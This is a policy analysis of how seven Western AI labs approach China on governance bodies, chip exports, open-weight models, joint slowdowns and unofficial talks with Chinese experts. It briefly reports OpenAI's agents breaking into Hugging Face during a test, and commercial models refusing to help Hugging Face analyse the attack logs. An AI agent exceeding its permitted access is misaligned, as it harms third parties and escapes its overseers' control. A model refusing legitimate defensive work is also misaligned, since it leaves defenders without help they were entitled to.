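On 8 May 2025, Altman testified to the Senate for the first time in two years. When asked how far behind China was, he said it was hard to tell but "not a huge amount of time". In 2023 he had asked Congress to license powerful models. Now he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and he hardly mentioned AI safety, according to *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations* (Goldman, 2025). His written testimony repeated the contrast he had drawn in the Washington Post between American-led AI built on democratic values and authoritarian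 AI. He told the senators that meeting demand for American-led AI would take more chips, data, energy and supercomputers.

The day before the hearing, the journalist Robert Wright argued in *Sam Altman Indicted by ChatGPT* (2025) that AI companies depict China as a grave peril because it persuades Washington to subsidise them and hold off on regulation. Altman's testimony fits that description well, since he asked for more infrastructure and lighter rules while warning about China. But the hearing was also about winning the AI race with China, so a witness who believed every word would probably have said much the same.

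### Doubts about chip controls

By August 2025 Altman was sceptical of export controls on chips, the policy at the centre of Anthropic's case. "You can export-control one thing, but maybe not the right thing," he told reporters, adding that people might build their own chip factories or find workarounds. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard also reported that he thought China had advantages in building inference capacity, the computing power that runs finished models for users. He said he was "worried about China", and he was no less concerned about the competition than Amodei.

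The evidence on chips only partly supports him. Chinese chipmaking is too far behind for new factories to make the controls ineffective within the next few years. His point about workarounds is better supported, since renting chips abroad and distillation have both helped Chinese developers keep up.

Soon after OpenAI released its first open-weight models since 2019, Altman said that competition from Chinese open models, including DeepSeek's, had influenced the decision. He said that without the release, the world would mostly have built on Chinese models. In February 2026 he called the progress of Chinese technology companies "remarkable" and said they were near the frontier in some areas and behind in others, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’ as Global Tech Race* (2026).

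### A body that would include China

OpenAI began discussing international governance again in 2026. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February, Altman said the world might need "something like an IAEA" that could respond rapidly to changing circumstances, as reported in Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

On 13 May 2026, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, briefed reporters in Washington. Asked about the summit, he said the United States could use its lead in AI to create a global body for the technology, and that countries "including China" could take part. According to *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Claims Journal, Washington would lead the body and China would be a member. It could resemble the IAEA, which sets safety standards for nuclear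 energy and includes China. Governments could set it up by linking CAISI, the American testing centre, with the AI safety institutes that other countries are creating.

The proposal builds on existing technical agencies and needs no new treaty. Its weakness was that the U.S. government would have to lead it, and White House officials had previously indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI. But officials had also said before leaving for Beijing that they would explore a regular channel with China on AI, so the idea Lehane raised that week was not entirely at odds with the administration's position.

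### A body that could slow AI down

On 8 June Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further, writing in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that there should ultimately be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. One of its goals should be to let the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety research and society's defences can keep up. They said coordination mattered because companies and countries find it hard to escape competitive incentives. Anthropic had issued a similar statement the week before, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

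Altman and Pachocki did not mention China, but their plan would hardly work without its participation. If only American and allied labs slowed down, Chinese developers, who are six to eight months behind, could catch up within the year, and few governments would accept a slowdown on those terms. A body that slows development would need the strongest competitors from the start and a way to check that they comply, whereas one that only sets testing standards could begin with allies and add others later.

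In the same post, Altman and Pachocki list building an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's three main goals and say AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. They argue that alignment research needs this help. But OpenAI was also asking for a way to slow AI development while planning to speed it up, and the post gives no criteria for when to slow down.

Altman moved a little further in late July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He said he agreed with many of the principles in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to help build an international framework for controlling the pace of AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI researchers had helped draft the letter.

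### The forum for those who follow the rules

Between those two statements, Altman put forward his most detailed proposal, a forum led by the United States. He first raised it on 17 June at the G7 summit in Évian, France, where the leaders had invited AI executives to lunch. According to the trade publication Capacity, he described it as a forum for discussion that would set "globally accepted standards for testing". Two weeks later he set it out in the Financial Times.

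SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) summarises the article. The forum would bring together government representatives, independent technical experts and others to set accepted standards and impartially analyse what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. It would also act as a check on the labs, whose commercial rivalry could otherwise push them into unsafe racing. Altman cited the IAEA, aviation safety rules and international financial standards as models.

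The forum would make the technology itself available "to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". On that wording, a country would qualify by its conduct, whatever its system of government, and a country that stays out or breaks the rules would presumably not receive it. Altman wrote that everyone on Earth should benefit from AI and decide for themselves how to use it, and he did not present exclusion as a punishment.

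Access mattered a great deal to the governments at Évian because, days earlier, the Trump administration had shut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models for security reasons, even for close allies. Lehane told reporters after the lunch that the forum's standards could be a pathway to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). But neither OpenAI nor the forum could guarantee access, since a future order from Washington could cut off a member that had followed every rule. Altman told the leaders that OpenAI, as an American company, would be governed by American law, though it recognised "the sovereignty of the democratic nations in this room", as reported in The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026).

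Many countries also seem to lose little by staying outside, because they can download Chinese open-weight models that trail the best American ones by months. China needs the offer least, because it makes those models. Access is a stronger incentive where a few months matter, especially in defending against cyberattacks, and where countries lack the computing power to run large models themselves. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%.

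Enforcement is the other gap. SiliconANGLE points out that inspectors can visit an enrichment plant or examine an aircraft, but outsiders can barely see into the data centres where labs train models. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged the G7 to adopt the companies' idea, provided that governments and civil society help write the standards and that the standards are binding.

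### How it compares with Anthropic's coalition

Amodei published the latest version of his proposal for a coalition of democracies in June, the same month Altman raised the forum. Both men draw on the same history. Amodei compared his original plan to Atoms for Peace. That initiative also led to the IAEA, but the Soviet Union belonged to the agency from the beginning.

| | OpenAI's May suggestion | OpenAI's July forum | Anthropic's coalition |
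|---|---|---|---|
| Is China inside from the start? | Potentially, as a member | Unclear | No |
| What must members accept? | Global safety standards | The forum's standards | Common safety rules, a ban on AI-powered repression, and denial of chips to adversaries |
| What do they receive? | A say in a global body | Access to the technology | Chips, a share of the economic benefits, and mutual defence |
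| Who leads? | The United States, through linked safety institutes | The United States, with other governments and independent experts | Like-minded democracies |

OpenAI's statements differ on the forum's stance on China. Altman's wording in the Financial Times would admit any nation that follows the rules, but Lehane had called the forum a space for "the different democratic countries" to work together at Évian. He tied it to democracy again on 15 July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), which describes a global framework "built on democratic values" and a "democratic AI stack", meaning chips, data centres and models from the United States and its partners. If the forum follows that design, it is closer to Anthropic's coalition than Altman's article suggests.

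The conditions for joining are still quite different. Anthropic's condition on repression amounts to asking Beijing for political change, whereas OpenAI's forum, as Altman describes it, would only require a government to follow safety standards. The Chinese government could conceivably do that without loosening political control at home. This lesser requirement makes Chinese membership more plausible, but it also means the forum would do little about the danger Amodei fears most, an authoritarian government with powerful AI. If Beijing joined and kept the rules, it would be entitled to the technology under Altman's wording. The US government, which restricts the chips China can buy, would be unlikely to agree to that.

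The proposals differ less on who decides. In both, the United States and its partners write the first rules, and anyone who joins later accepts them. Altman insists that the labs should not be in charge. "Citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules," he wrote in the article (quoted in Reece, 2026). But Chinese officials have no obvious reason to prefer rules made by American voters to rules made by American companies. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which is to have its headquarters in Shanghai. An invitation to join an American-led forum would have to compete with this organization.

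Some critics reject the premise that either the United States or China must lead. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) notes that Altman's article did not mention the United Nations. Chesterman and Hall, who both served on a UN advisory body on AI, proposed an international AI agency that middle powers such as Britain, Japan and India could start building at once. They wrote that the United States and China would be indispensable in the long run but should not be able to hold up the process at the outset. This plan avoids the quarrel over who leads, but for the first few years it leaves out the two countries whose companies build nearly all of the models in question.

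### Did OpenAI change its mind?

There is good evidence for part of the simplest reading of the record, which is that OpenAI began as an internationalist, turned hawkish once Chinese competition became serious, and returned to cooperation in 2026 as the risks grew. Altman asked Congress for licensing in 2023 and for light rules in 2025. By June 2026, OpenAI was asking Congress to require government evaluations of the most capable models, in a policy agenda it published (OpenAI 2026). The audience in Washington was much the same throughout, so OpenAI's position on domestic regulation does seem to have changed and then partly changed back. The 2026 agenda is also evidence against Wright's explanation, at least in its simple form, because a company that emphasized China only to avoid regulation would not ask for compulsory testing.

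Altman's tone on China has hardened since 2023, but this could reflect a change of audience as easily as a change of view. He spoke most warmly to a Chinese audience in Beijing in 2023, and his harshest statements since then were for Washington Post readers, US senators and US officials. No later speech by him to a Chinese audience is available for comparison.

On 13 May 2026, Lehane said that China could belong to a global body. Five weeks later, beside the G7 leaders, he spoke of a forum for democratic countries. The difference is easier to explain by his audience than by a change in OpenAI's position. In May, reporters had asked about a summit with Xi, and in June he was describing a lunch with the leaders of democracies. Still, OpenAI may have rethought China's role in those five weeks, and the shutdown of foreign access to Anthropic's models had given allies a new worry for the company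 to address.

OpenAI's reasons for releasing open models have also changed to suit the audience. Altman told the Beijing conference that open models would help with safety, and he told American readers that they would strengthen the coalition. By August 2025, OpenAI's stated purpose was to stop the world from building on Chinese models. These reasons are compatible, though, and the last one partly reflects DeepSeek's success.

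A wish to please its audience doesn't fully explain OpenAI's statements either. Altman recommended dialogue with China in the middle of a call to arms, and Lehane suggested a global body in a city whose government disliked the idea. Since 2024 the company has fairly consistently held that the United States should lead in AI and that the most serious risks need some international body. It stresses whichever view suits the occasion, and the role it gives China changes accordingly.

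OpenAI's offer to China is less firm than the headlines in May implied. Lehane made it orally, in reply to a question, and qualified it with "potentially". The 3 June policy agenda, Altman and Pachocki's post five days later and Lehane's 15 July essay all discuss international standards or institutions, but none of them names China.

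## Where do Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Mistral stand?

The other five labs have said less about China than Anthropic and OpenAI, and most have addressed only one or two of the five questions. Google DeepMind's position is the fullest and comes mainly from its co-founder, Demis Hassabis. Microsoft and Meta talk about China mainly as a competitor for users in the rest of the world. Elon Musk's remarks for xAI are scattered, and Mistral argues for Europe's independence from both the United States and China. All five companies, or their parents, signed a July 2026 letter that defends open-weight models but does not mention China.

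### Google DeepMind: international rules, starting in America

Hassabis ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Infobae's *Sebastian Mallaby advirtió que la humanidad atraviesa un momento de peligro* (2026). He has long argued that national rules for AI aren't enough. After the Paris summit in February 2025, he said that rules have "to be international" because nations will otherwise compete, and he saw the world's poor record on climate as a bad sign (Axios (2025)). That June, he told a London audience that cooperation was essential because AI crosses every border, but that it looked "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context", according to The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’* (2025).

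He was more specific about China in April 2026. He said Google DeepMind was only one actor, alongside five or six other leaders, "and there's China as well, and the Chinese labs", so he wanted more international coordination on safety (Ahmed, 2026, *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*). He clearly argued for involving China, but didn't say who should meet or what they should agree on.

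Hassabis thinks the American lead is small. In January 2026 he told CNBC that Chinese models, such as those from Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, might be "only a matter of months behind", closer than they had seemed a year or two earlier (Gülen, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*). He blamed the lack of Chinese scientific breakthroughs on mindset more than on talent or hardware (TechCentral.ie, 2026, *DeepMind CEO*). A month later, at the New Delhi summit, he said that the West was "slightly" ahead (BBC, *Urgent research needed to tackle AI threats, says Google AI boss*). Both remarks are consistent with a lead of six to eight months, the estimate that evaluators' results best support.

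Amodei thinks China cannot build stronger models than America's without American chips. But if mindset is the main obstacle to Chinese breakthroughs, as Hassabis suggests, export controls do not address it. The two men were discussing slightly different things, since a lab could build the strongest model without a breakthrough by spending more on known methods. Still, Hassabis's explanation gives less reason to centre a China policy on chips, as Amodei does.

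Google itself has commented on chips only indirectly. In its March 2025 submission for the White House's AI action plan, it complained that the previous administration's export rules put a disproportionate burden on American cloud companies. It was objecting mainly to the diffusion rule, which limited chip sales to third countries, so the complaint doesn't show whether Google would sell advanced chips to China. In February 2026, Google's threat intelligence group reported that someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy its reasoning. Google treats such copying as theft of intellectual property but, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it did not single out Chinese companies.

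At the G7 summit in June 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both called for an American-led coalition to shape international AI rules, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, which relied on CNBC's anonymous sources. Amodei wanted China excluded from cooperation on chips and access to frontier models, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Neither article says Hassabis wanted this too, so his support for a coalition is weak evidence that he wants China kept out.

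Four weeks later he published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposes a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes how it would work. At first, labs would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for deception and dangerous cyber and biological abilities. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

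The rules would cover every frontier model "no matter their country of origin", open or closed. A Chinese developer would face the same test as Google, and its model could stay on the American market if it passed. Hassabis expects developers to want the tests because being classed as a frontier lab would carry prestige. He hopes the American body will be a starting point for shared international standards, but ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why China would heed it.

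Access to American customers would give Chinese developers some reason to comply, but an open-weight developer doesn't need to deploy anything in the United States. Moonshot can publish a model's weights from Beijing, and the American body could then act only against the businesses and cloud companies that host it. Amodei has pointed out that banning American businesses from using open models would do little to stop attackers, and the same objection applies here. Hassabis told Axios that dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could be in open models within 18 months, beyond any government's control. His proposal would be weakest against that danger unless China also tested models before release.

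The same gap affects a slowdown. In January 2026 Hassabis said that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use unless the rest of the world agreed at least to minimum standards. An American body cannot secure that agreement. He nevertheless backed Amodei's September call to slow down, saying the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

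On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said he wanted the G20 to agree on AI when Britain hosts its summit in 2027, and his office said he had spoken to Hassabis and Amodei two days earlier (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Hassabis supported Burnham's message and said he looked forward to working with governments, according to Sina's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026). China belongs to the G20 but not to the G7, so this route fits Hassabis's original argument better than the June coalition did.

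### Microsoft: the contest for other countries

On 27 February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to change the diffusion rule, which capped the computing power that American companies could install in a middle tier of countries including Switzerland, Poland, Israel, India and Singapore. Smith objected to the caps but accepted security standards for the data centres. He warned that customers who couldn't count on American supply would turn to China. He was thinking of 5G mobile networks, where Huawei had won much of the world market.

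Anthropic, which wanted the rule tightened, also cited Chinese competition. It feared that chips would reach China through countries in the middle tier, while Microsoft feared that other countries would turn to Chinese technology if American companies sold them less. Anthropic had the better case on hardware, because China was making too few AI chips to supply much of the world, but Microsoft's warning was stronger on models, which any country can download. The administration scrapped the rule in May 2025.

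That month Smith testified beside Altman at the Senate hearing on winning the AI race. Smith said the most important factor would be whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. Anthropic, by contrast, puts model capability first.

He also said that Microsoft did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app, because their data could end up in China and the answers might reflect Chinese propaganda. Yet Microsoft had offered DeepSeek's R1 model to its cloud customers since January. The app sends users' questions to DeepSeek, whereas Microsoft runs the downloaded weights on its own servers, which deals with the privacy problem. Smith said that Microsoft had also altered the model to remove harmful effects. However, Microsoft can remove bias or hidden flaws only if it finds them.

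In January 2026 Smith told the Financial Times that Chinese open models, helped by state subsidies, were gaining users outside the West, particularly in Africa. He wanted development banks to help pay for data centres and electricity there so that American models would cost less to use.

Microsoft took its clearest position on chip sales to China itself in November 2025, when it backed the GAIN AI Act. The bill would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. This would have restricted the trade without banning it, and also helped Microsoft get chips. Congress left the measure out of that year's defence bill. Microsoft has no readily identifiable position on safety talks with Chinese experts or on slowing AI development jointly with China.

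### Meta: an American standard for open models

Meta argues that the US benefits if the world builds on American open models. On an earnings call in January 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1, Mark Zuckerberg said that there would be a global open-source standard and that it mattered for America's national advantage that the standard be American. Meta told the White House in March that open models were essential to staying ahead of China. Altman gave much the same reason for OpenAI's open release that August.

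In July 2024, Zuckerberg addressed the objection that Chinese developers can use open American models too. He wrote that closing the models wouldn't keep them from China, because Chinese spies could steal weights small enough to fit on a thumb drive, and that it would put startups, universities and small companies at a disadvantage. He thought it unrealistic to expect a lead of several years over China and preferred to rely on a faster, more open American industry.

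Zuckerberg was right to doubt that a long lead was achievable. His theft argument is weaker, because labs can defend against spies and stealing one model doesn't automatically give a thief the next. Meta also became more cautious. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

He later resisted Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* in The Brussels Times. Meta does not seem to have taken a public position on selling chips to China or on safety talks with Chinese experts. Brookings lists Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, among the guests at the G7 meeting in June, but the published accounts of the coalition proposal name only Amodei, Hassabis and Altman.

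### xAI: Musk's optimism about cooperation

In July 2023, the month he launched xAI, Musk was unusually hopeful about China. He had recently visited Beijing and said he had warned officials there that a superintelligent AI could end up running the country in place of the Communist Party. He believed that they had taken the point and that China would join an international effort to regulate AI. His argument relies on the government's interest in its own survival, so it doesn't require Beijing to share American values. Amodei used similar reasoning about biological weapons in 2026, but much more narrowly.

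Musk's later remarks are mostly about China's strength. In August 2025 he predicted that Chinese companies would be xAI's toughest competitors, because they had far more electricity than American ones and were very good at building hardware. In January 2026 he said that on current trends China would have far more AI computing power than the rest of the world, and that it would work out how to make the chips.

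Musk expects China's chip shortage to end. The evidence on Chinese chipmaking suggests that it will last for the next few years, and power stations can't make up for a lack of chips. But he could well be right over a decade.

None of this amounts to a policy, and Musk has no clear position on whether American firms should sell chips to China. He endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026. xAI is now part of Musk's SpaceX, and under the name SpaceXAI it was a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in July 2026 to support open models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

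### Mistral: independence from both

Mistral is the only one of the seven labs based in the European Union, and it sees dependence on America as a problem in its own right. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argues that European governments and companies need AI they can run and control themselves. In June 2025 Mistral announced a European computing service as an alternative to the big American cloud companies. Open weights serve the same purpose, because a customer who has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the American or Chinese government does. The June 2026 shutdown of foreign access to Anthropic's models showed that losing access was a practical concern.

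At Davos in January 2026, Mensch also called the idea that China is well behind a "fairy tale" and said that Chinese open-source technology was probably worrying the heads of American companies. His claim is overstated if it means the gap has disappeared, but it is close to what Hassabis said the same month. It also supports Mistral's view that Europe needn't treat American models as its only serious option.

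Mistral offers only partial independence, because its computing service was to start with 18,000 Nvidia chips and a change in American export policy could still hurt it. In public, Mistral focuses on where Europe gets its AI and says little about how anyone should deal with China. It has no identifiable position on chip sales to China, safety talks with Chinese experts or a joint slowdown.

### The July 2026 letter on open-weight models

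The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, appeared on 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. The Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models and threatening sanctions over distillation, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026).

The letter has no named individual author. Fortune (2026) described the signatories as a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft, and the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that Microsoft had "shepherded" it. Microsoft hosts the text, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicised it in his first post on X. The companies leading the campaign have a commercial interest in it, most obviously Nvidia, which sells chips to those who run the models.

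AI News (2026) counted about two dozen signatories on the first day, including Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. By 3 August there were more than 270, including Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Reports conflicted on whether OpenAI had signed, but Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists it as a signatory. OpenAI was absent on the first day and signed over the weekend, after Altman had expressed support on X. Anthropic is the only one of the seven labs missing from the list. No leading Chinese AI developer signed, though the Chinese computer maker Lenovo did.

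The signatories made four main requests of American policymakers:

1. Give startups and researchers more access to computing power.
2. Pay for shared datasets, evaluation frameworks and other tools for training models.
3. Avoid "premature restrictions on open models".
4. Treat distillation as a normal technique, and deal with unlawful copying of closed models through targeted legal and commercial measures.

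They acknowledged that developers can't control open weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that a ban would be the wrong response, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and because more people can find the flaws in an open model. They also argued that relying on a few closed models would leave everyone exposed if one failed or was breached.

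The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that month gave them a useful example. Axios reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused to help because of their security restrictions, so it used open models that it could run itself. ChinaTechNews reports that it relied on a Chinese one. The incident shows that refusals can hinder defenders, and that a Chinese model can be useful to an American company in an emergency. It doesn't show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall, a claim Amodei disputed when he explained Anthropic's position. A closed lab could also solve part of the problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted model.

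The letter's effect on Chinese models is less clear than its timing suggests. The letter uses the word "American" throughout, and its signatories want the United States to lead in building open AI. A government could grant nearly everything they asked for, including freedom for American open models, and still ban Kimi K3. But their arguments about lower prices, competition and customer control apply to models from any country. Chinese companies also make nearly all the leading open models, so banning Chinese models would remove much of what the signatories were defending.

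Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, went further than the letter, saying that a ban would "create an awful precedent" and that Chinese models could push prices down (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters the day before the letter appeared that "having more models is a good thing", but he did not directly oppose a ban. A signature is therefore good evidence that a company opposes early restrictions on open models in general, but only moderate evidence that it wants Chinese models to remain available.

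The letter's passage on distillation allowed companies with different complaints to sign. In a memo to the House of Representatives, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of copying its models, and it could still call that unlawful extraction. Companies that train on other models' outputs could point to the letter's defence of distillation as a normal technique. The letter doesn't define the boundary between normal distillation and unlawful extraction, which matters most in the dispute with Chinese developers.

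### The seven companies compared

The table gives each company's most relevant statement on each question, which isn't always its latest. "None identified" means no clear public position is known. "Letter" refers to the July 2026 open-weights letter, which SpaceX signed for xAI and Google signed for Google DeepMind. Four companies' entries on Chinese use of American models are based only on this letter, which covers distillation but not whether Chinese firms should be allowed as customers.

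| Company | Safety talks with China | Chip sales to China | Chinese use of American models | Chinese open-weight models | Joint slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For, "when possible" (May 2026) | Against (July 2026) | Against (December 2025) | Against a ban; wants all capable models tested (July 2026) | For slower development, with democracies keeping a large lead (September 2026) |
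| OpenAI | China could join a global body (May 2026) | Doubts that controls work (August 2025) | Blocks users in China (July 2024); accuses DeepSeek of distillation (February 2026) | Sought bans on risky models in some countries (March 2025); signed letter (July 2026) | Wants an international body able to slow AI; China not named (June 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | For more international coordination (April 2026) | None identified; Google criticised the wider export rules (March 2025) | Google calls copying Gemini theft (February 2026) | Same tests as other frontier models; Google signed letter (both July 2026) | Useful only if the world agrees (January 2026); backed Amodei's call (September 2026) |
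| Microsoft | None identified | American buyers first (November 2025) | Against unlawful copying, for other distillation (letter, July 2026) | Hosts DeepSeek's R1 but bars staff from its app (May 2025); signed letter (July 2026) | None identified |
| Meta | None identified | None identified | Against unlawful copying, for other distillation (letter, July 2026) | Wants the open standard to be American (January 2025); signed letter (July 2026) | Resisted Amodei's call (September 2026) |
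| xAI | For cooperation on regulation (July 2023) | None identified | Against unlawful copying, for other distillation (letter, July 2026) | SpaceX signed letter (July 2026) | Backed Amodei's call (September 2026) |
| Mistral | None identified | None identified | Against unlawful copying, for other distillation (letter, July 2026) | Signed letter (July 2026) | None identified |

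## What dealings have these companies had with Chinese developers?

Several frontier labs have met Chinese AI experts in private, but they have had few known dealings with the companies that build China's models. Most of the Chinese participants in these talks have been academics and policy specialists. In business, OpenAI and Anthropic have shut out Chinese customers, while Microsoft kept selling to them and Meta tried to buy a startup with Chinese roots.

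### The Geneva talks of 2023

The best-known meetings took place in Geneva in July and October 2023, and the Financial Times revealed them the following January. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere sent scientists and policy experts to meet people from Tsinghua University in Beijing and other institutions backed by the Chinese state. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, brought them together, according to Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024), which retells the Financial Times story.

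Accounts of the agenda differ in emphasis. *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (Cohen, 2024) mentions misinformation and threats to social cohesion. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* describes a broader discussion of AI's risks, meant to encourage investment in safety research and eventually to find a scientific way to build stronger systems safely. One source told the Financial Times that international safety standards were impossible unless this group agreed, and that if it did, "it's much easier to get others on board".

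No account mentions a Chinese company at the talks, so the Italian paper's headline is misleading. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend. Tsinghua has close ties to the industry (Zhipu grew out of one of its laboratories), but a professor can't commit a company to anything. Google DeepMind knew about the talks and did not attend.

It is also unclear how far governments were involved. Firstpost writes that the White House and British and Chinese officials supported the meetings, but Il Sole 24 Ore says only that the organisers briefed them beforehand. Both cite an unnamed negotiator who was present. The weaker claim is safer, and it still means that the White House knew about the meetings in advance.

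It is not known who went, how senior they were or whether they agreed on anything. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Tsinghua declined to comment. The participants planned further meetings on keeping AI systems within laws and social norms, but there is no public record of whether those meetings took place.

The American and Chinese governments held official talks on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024, separate from the unofficial ones. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists delegates from ministries and government agencies but none from companies.

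### Unofficial talks since then

The two governments did not follow up their Geneva meeting for two years, but unofficial talks, known as Track II dialogues, became more common. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 12 between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in several of these talks, describes exchanges among experts and companies as fairly active even while official dialogue had largely stalled.

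It is much harder to find out which companies attend Track II dialogues. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2026) records an off-the-record meeting in Beijing in October 2025, the eighth in its series, where former officials, academics and people from industry discussed semiconductors and other matters. But "industry" could mean a frontier lab, a chipmaker or a bank.

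In the clearest recent case, a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026 and briefed technical staff on China's approach to AI safety. Summarising a Politico report in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, Maxwell (2026) writes that the delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington. The subjects included Chinese research and the possibility of coordinating a slowdown in AI development. According to Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia's international work, the Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks.

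Those are the right questions to ask after Amodei called for slower development in September and Altman and Hassabis backed him. OpenAI's staff were putting them to a safety organisation, which suggests that the labs hear little from Chinese developers directly. Concordia can report what those developers think but can't promise that they would slow down.

Google DeepMind has also taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted, which is more than it did in 2023. Anthropic did not answer Politico's request for comment, but that is only weak evidence that it has not met with Concordia.

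Some evidence suggests that Track II talks can contribute to agreements between governments. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part in talks about military AI, credits them with preparing the ground for the 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his account is plausible. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Scott Kennedy of the think tank CSIS adds that such talks need some government support on both sides, and other participants find the Trump administration less engaged than its predecessors.

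Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology who attended several of these dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, told the same reporters that people speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a public consensus. Without one, though, outsiders can't tell a lab that engages seriously from one that sends a junior employee to take notes.

### The commitments signed at Seoul

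On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The list in Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* includes all seven of the Western labs and one leading Chinese developer, Zhipu. The pledge is voluntary. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, each company promised to:

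1. Assess the risks of its models at every stage, from development to use.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would become unacceptable.
3. Explain how it will find and apply safeguards that keep its models below those thresholds.
4. Keep investing in its ability to evaluate safety.
5. Refrain from developing or deploying a model if it cannot reduce the risks sufficiently.

The companies also agreed to publish their safety frameworks. Each company sets its own thresholds, so OpenAI's and Zhipu's could differ widely without either company breaking its promise. If both publish their frameworks, each can at least see the other's thresholds.

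None of these promises requires the signatories to talk to one another, and there is no public sign that signing led to any contact between Zhipu and a Western lab. The political setting worsened in January 2025, when the American government put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to it.

Zhipu's signature on the company pledge at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit did not commit the Chinese government. At the end of the summit, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, but China did not join them, as the law firm Freshfields noted. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined the company pledge by February 2025.

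In August 2026, Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights, which was close to what it had promised in the Seoul pledge. That commitment may have influenced the decision, but a developer worried about its model's hacking ability would have had good reason to wait even without the pledge.

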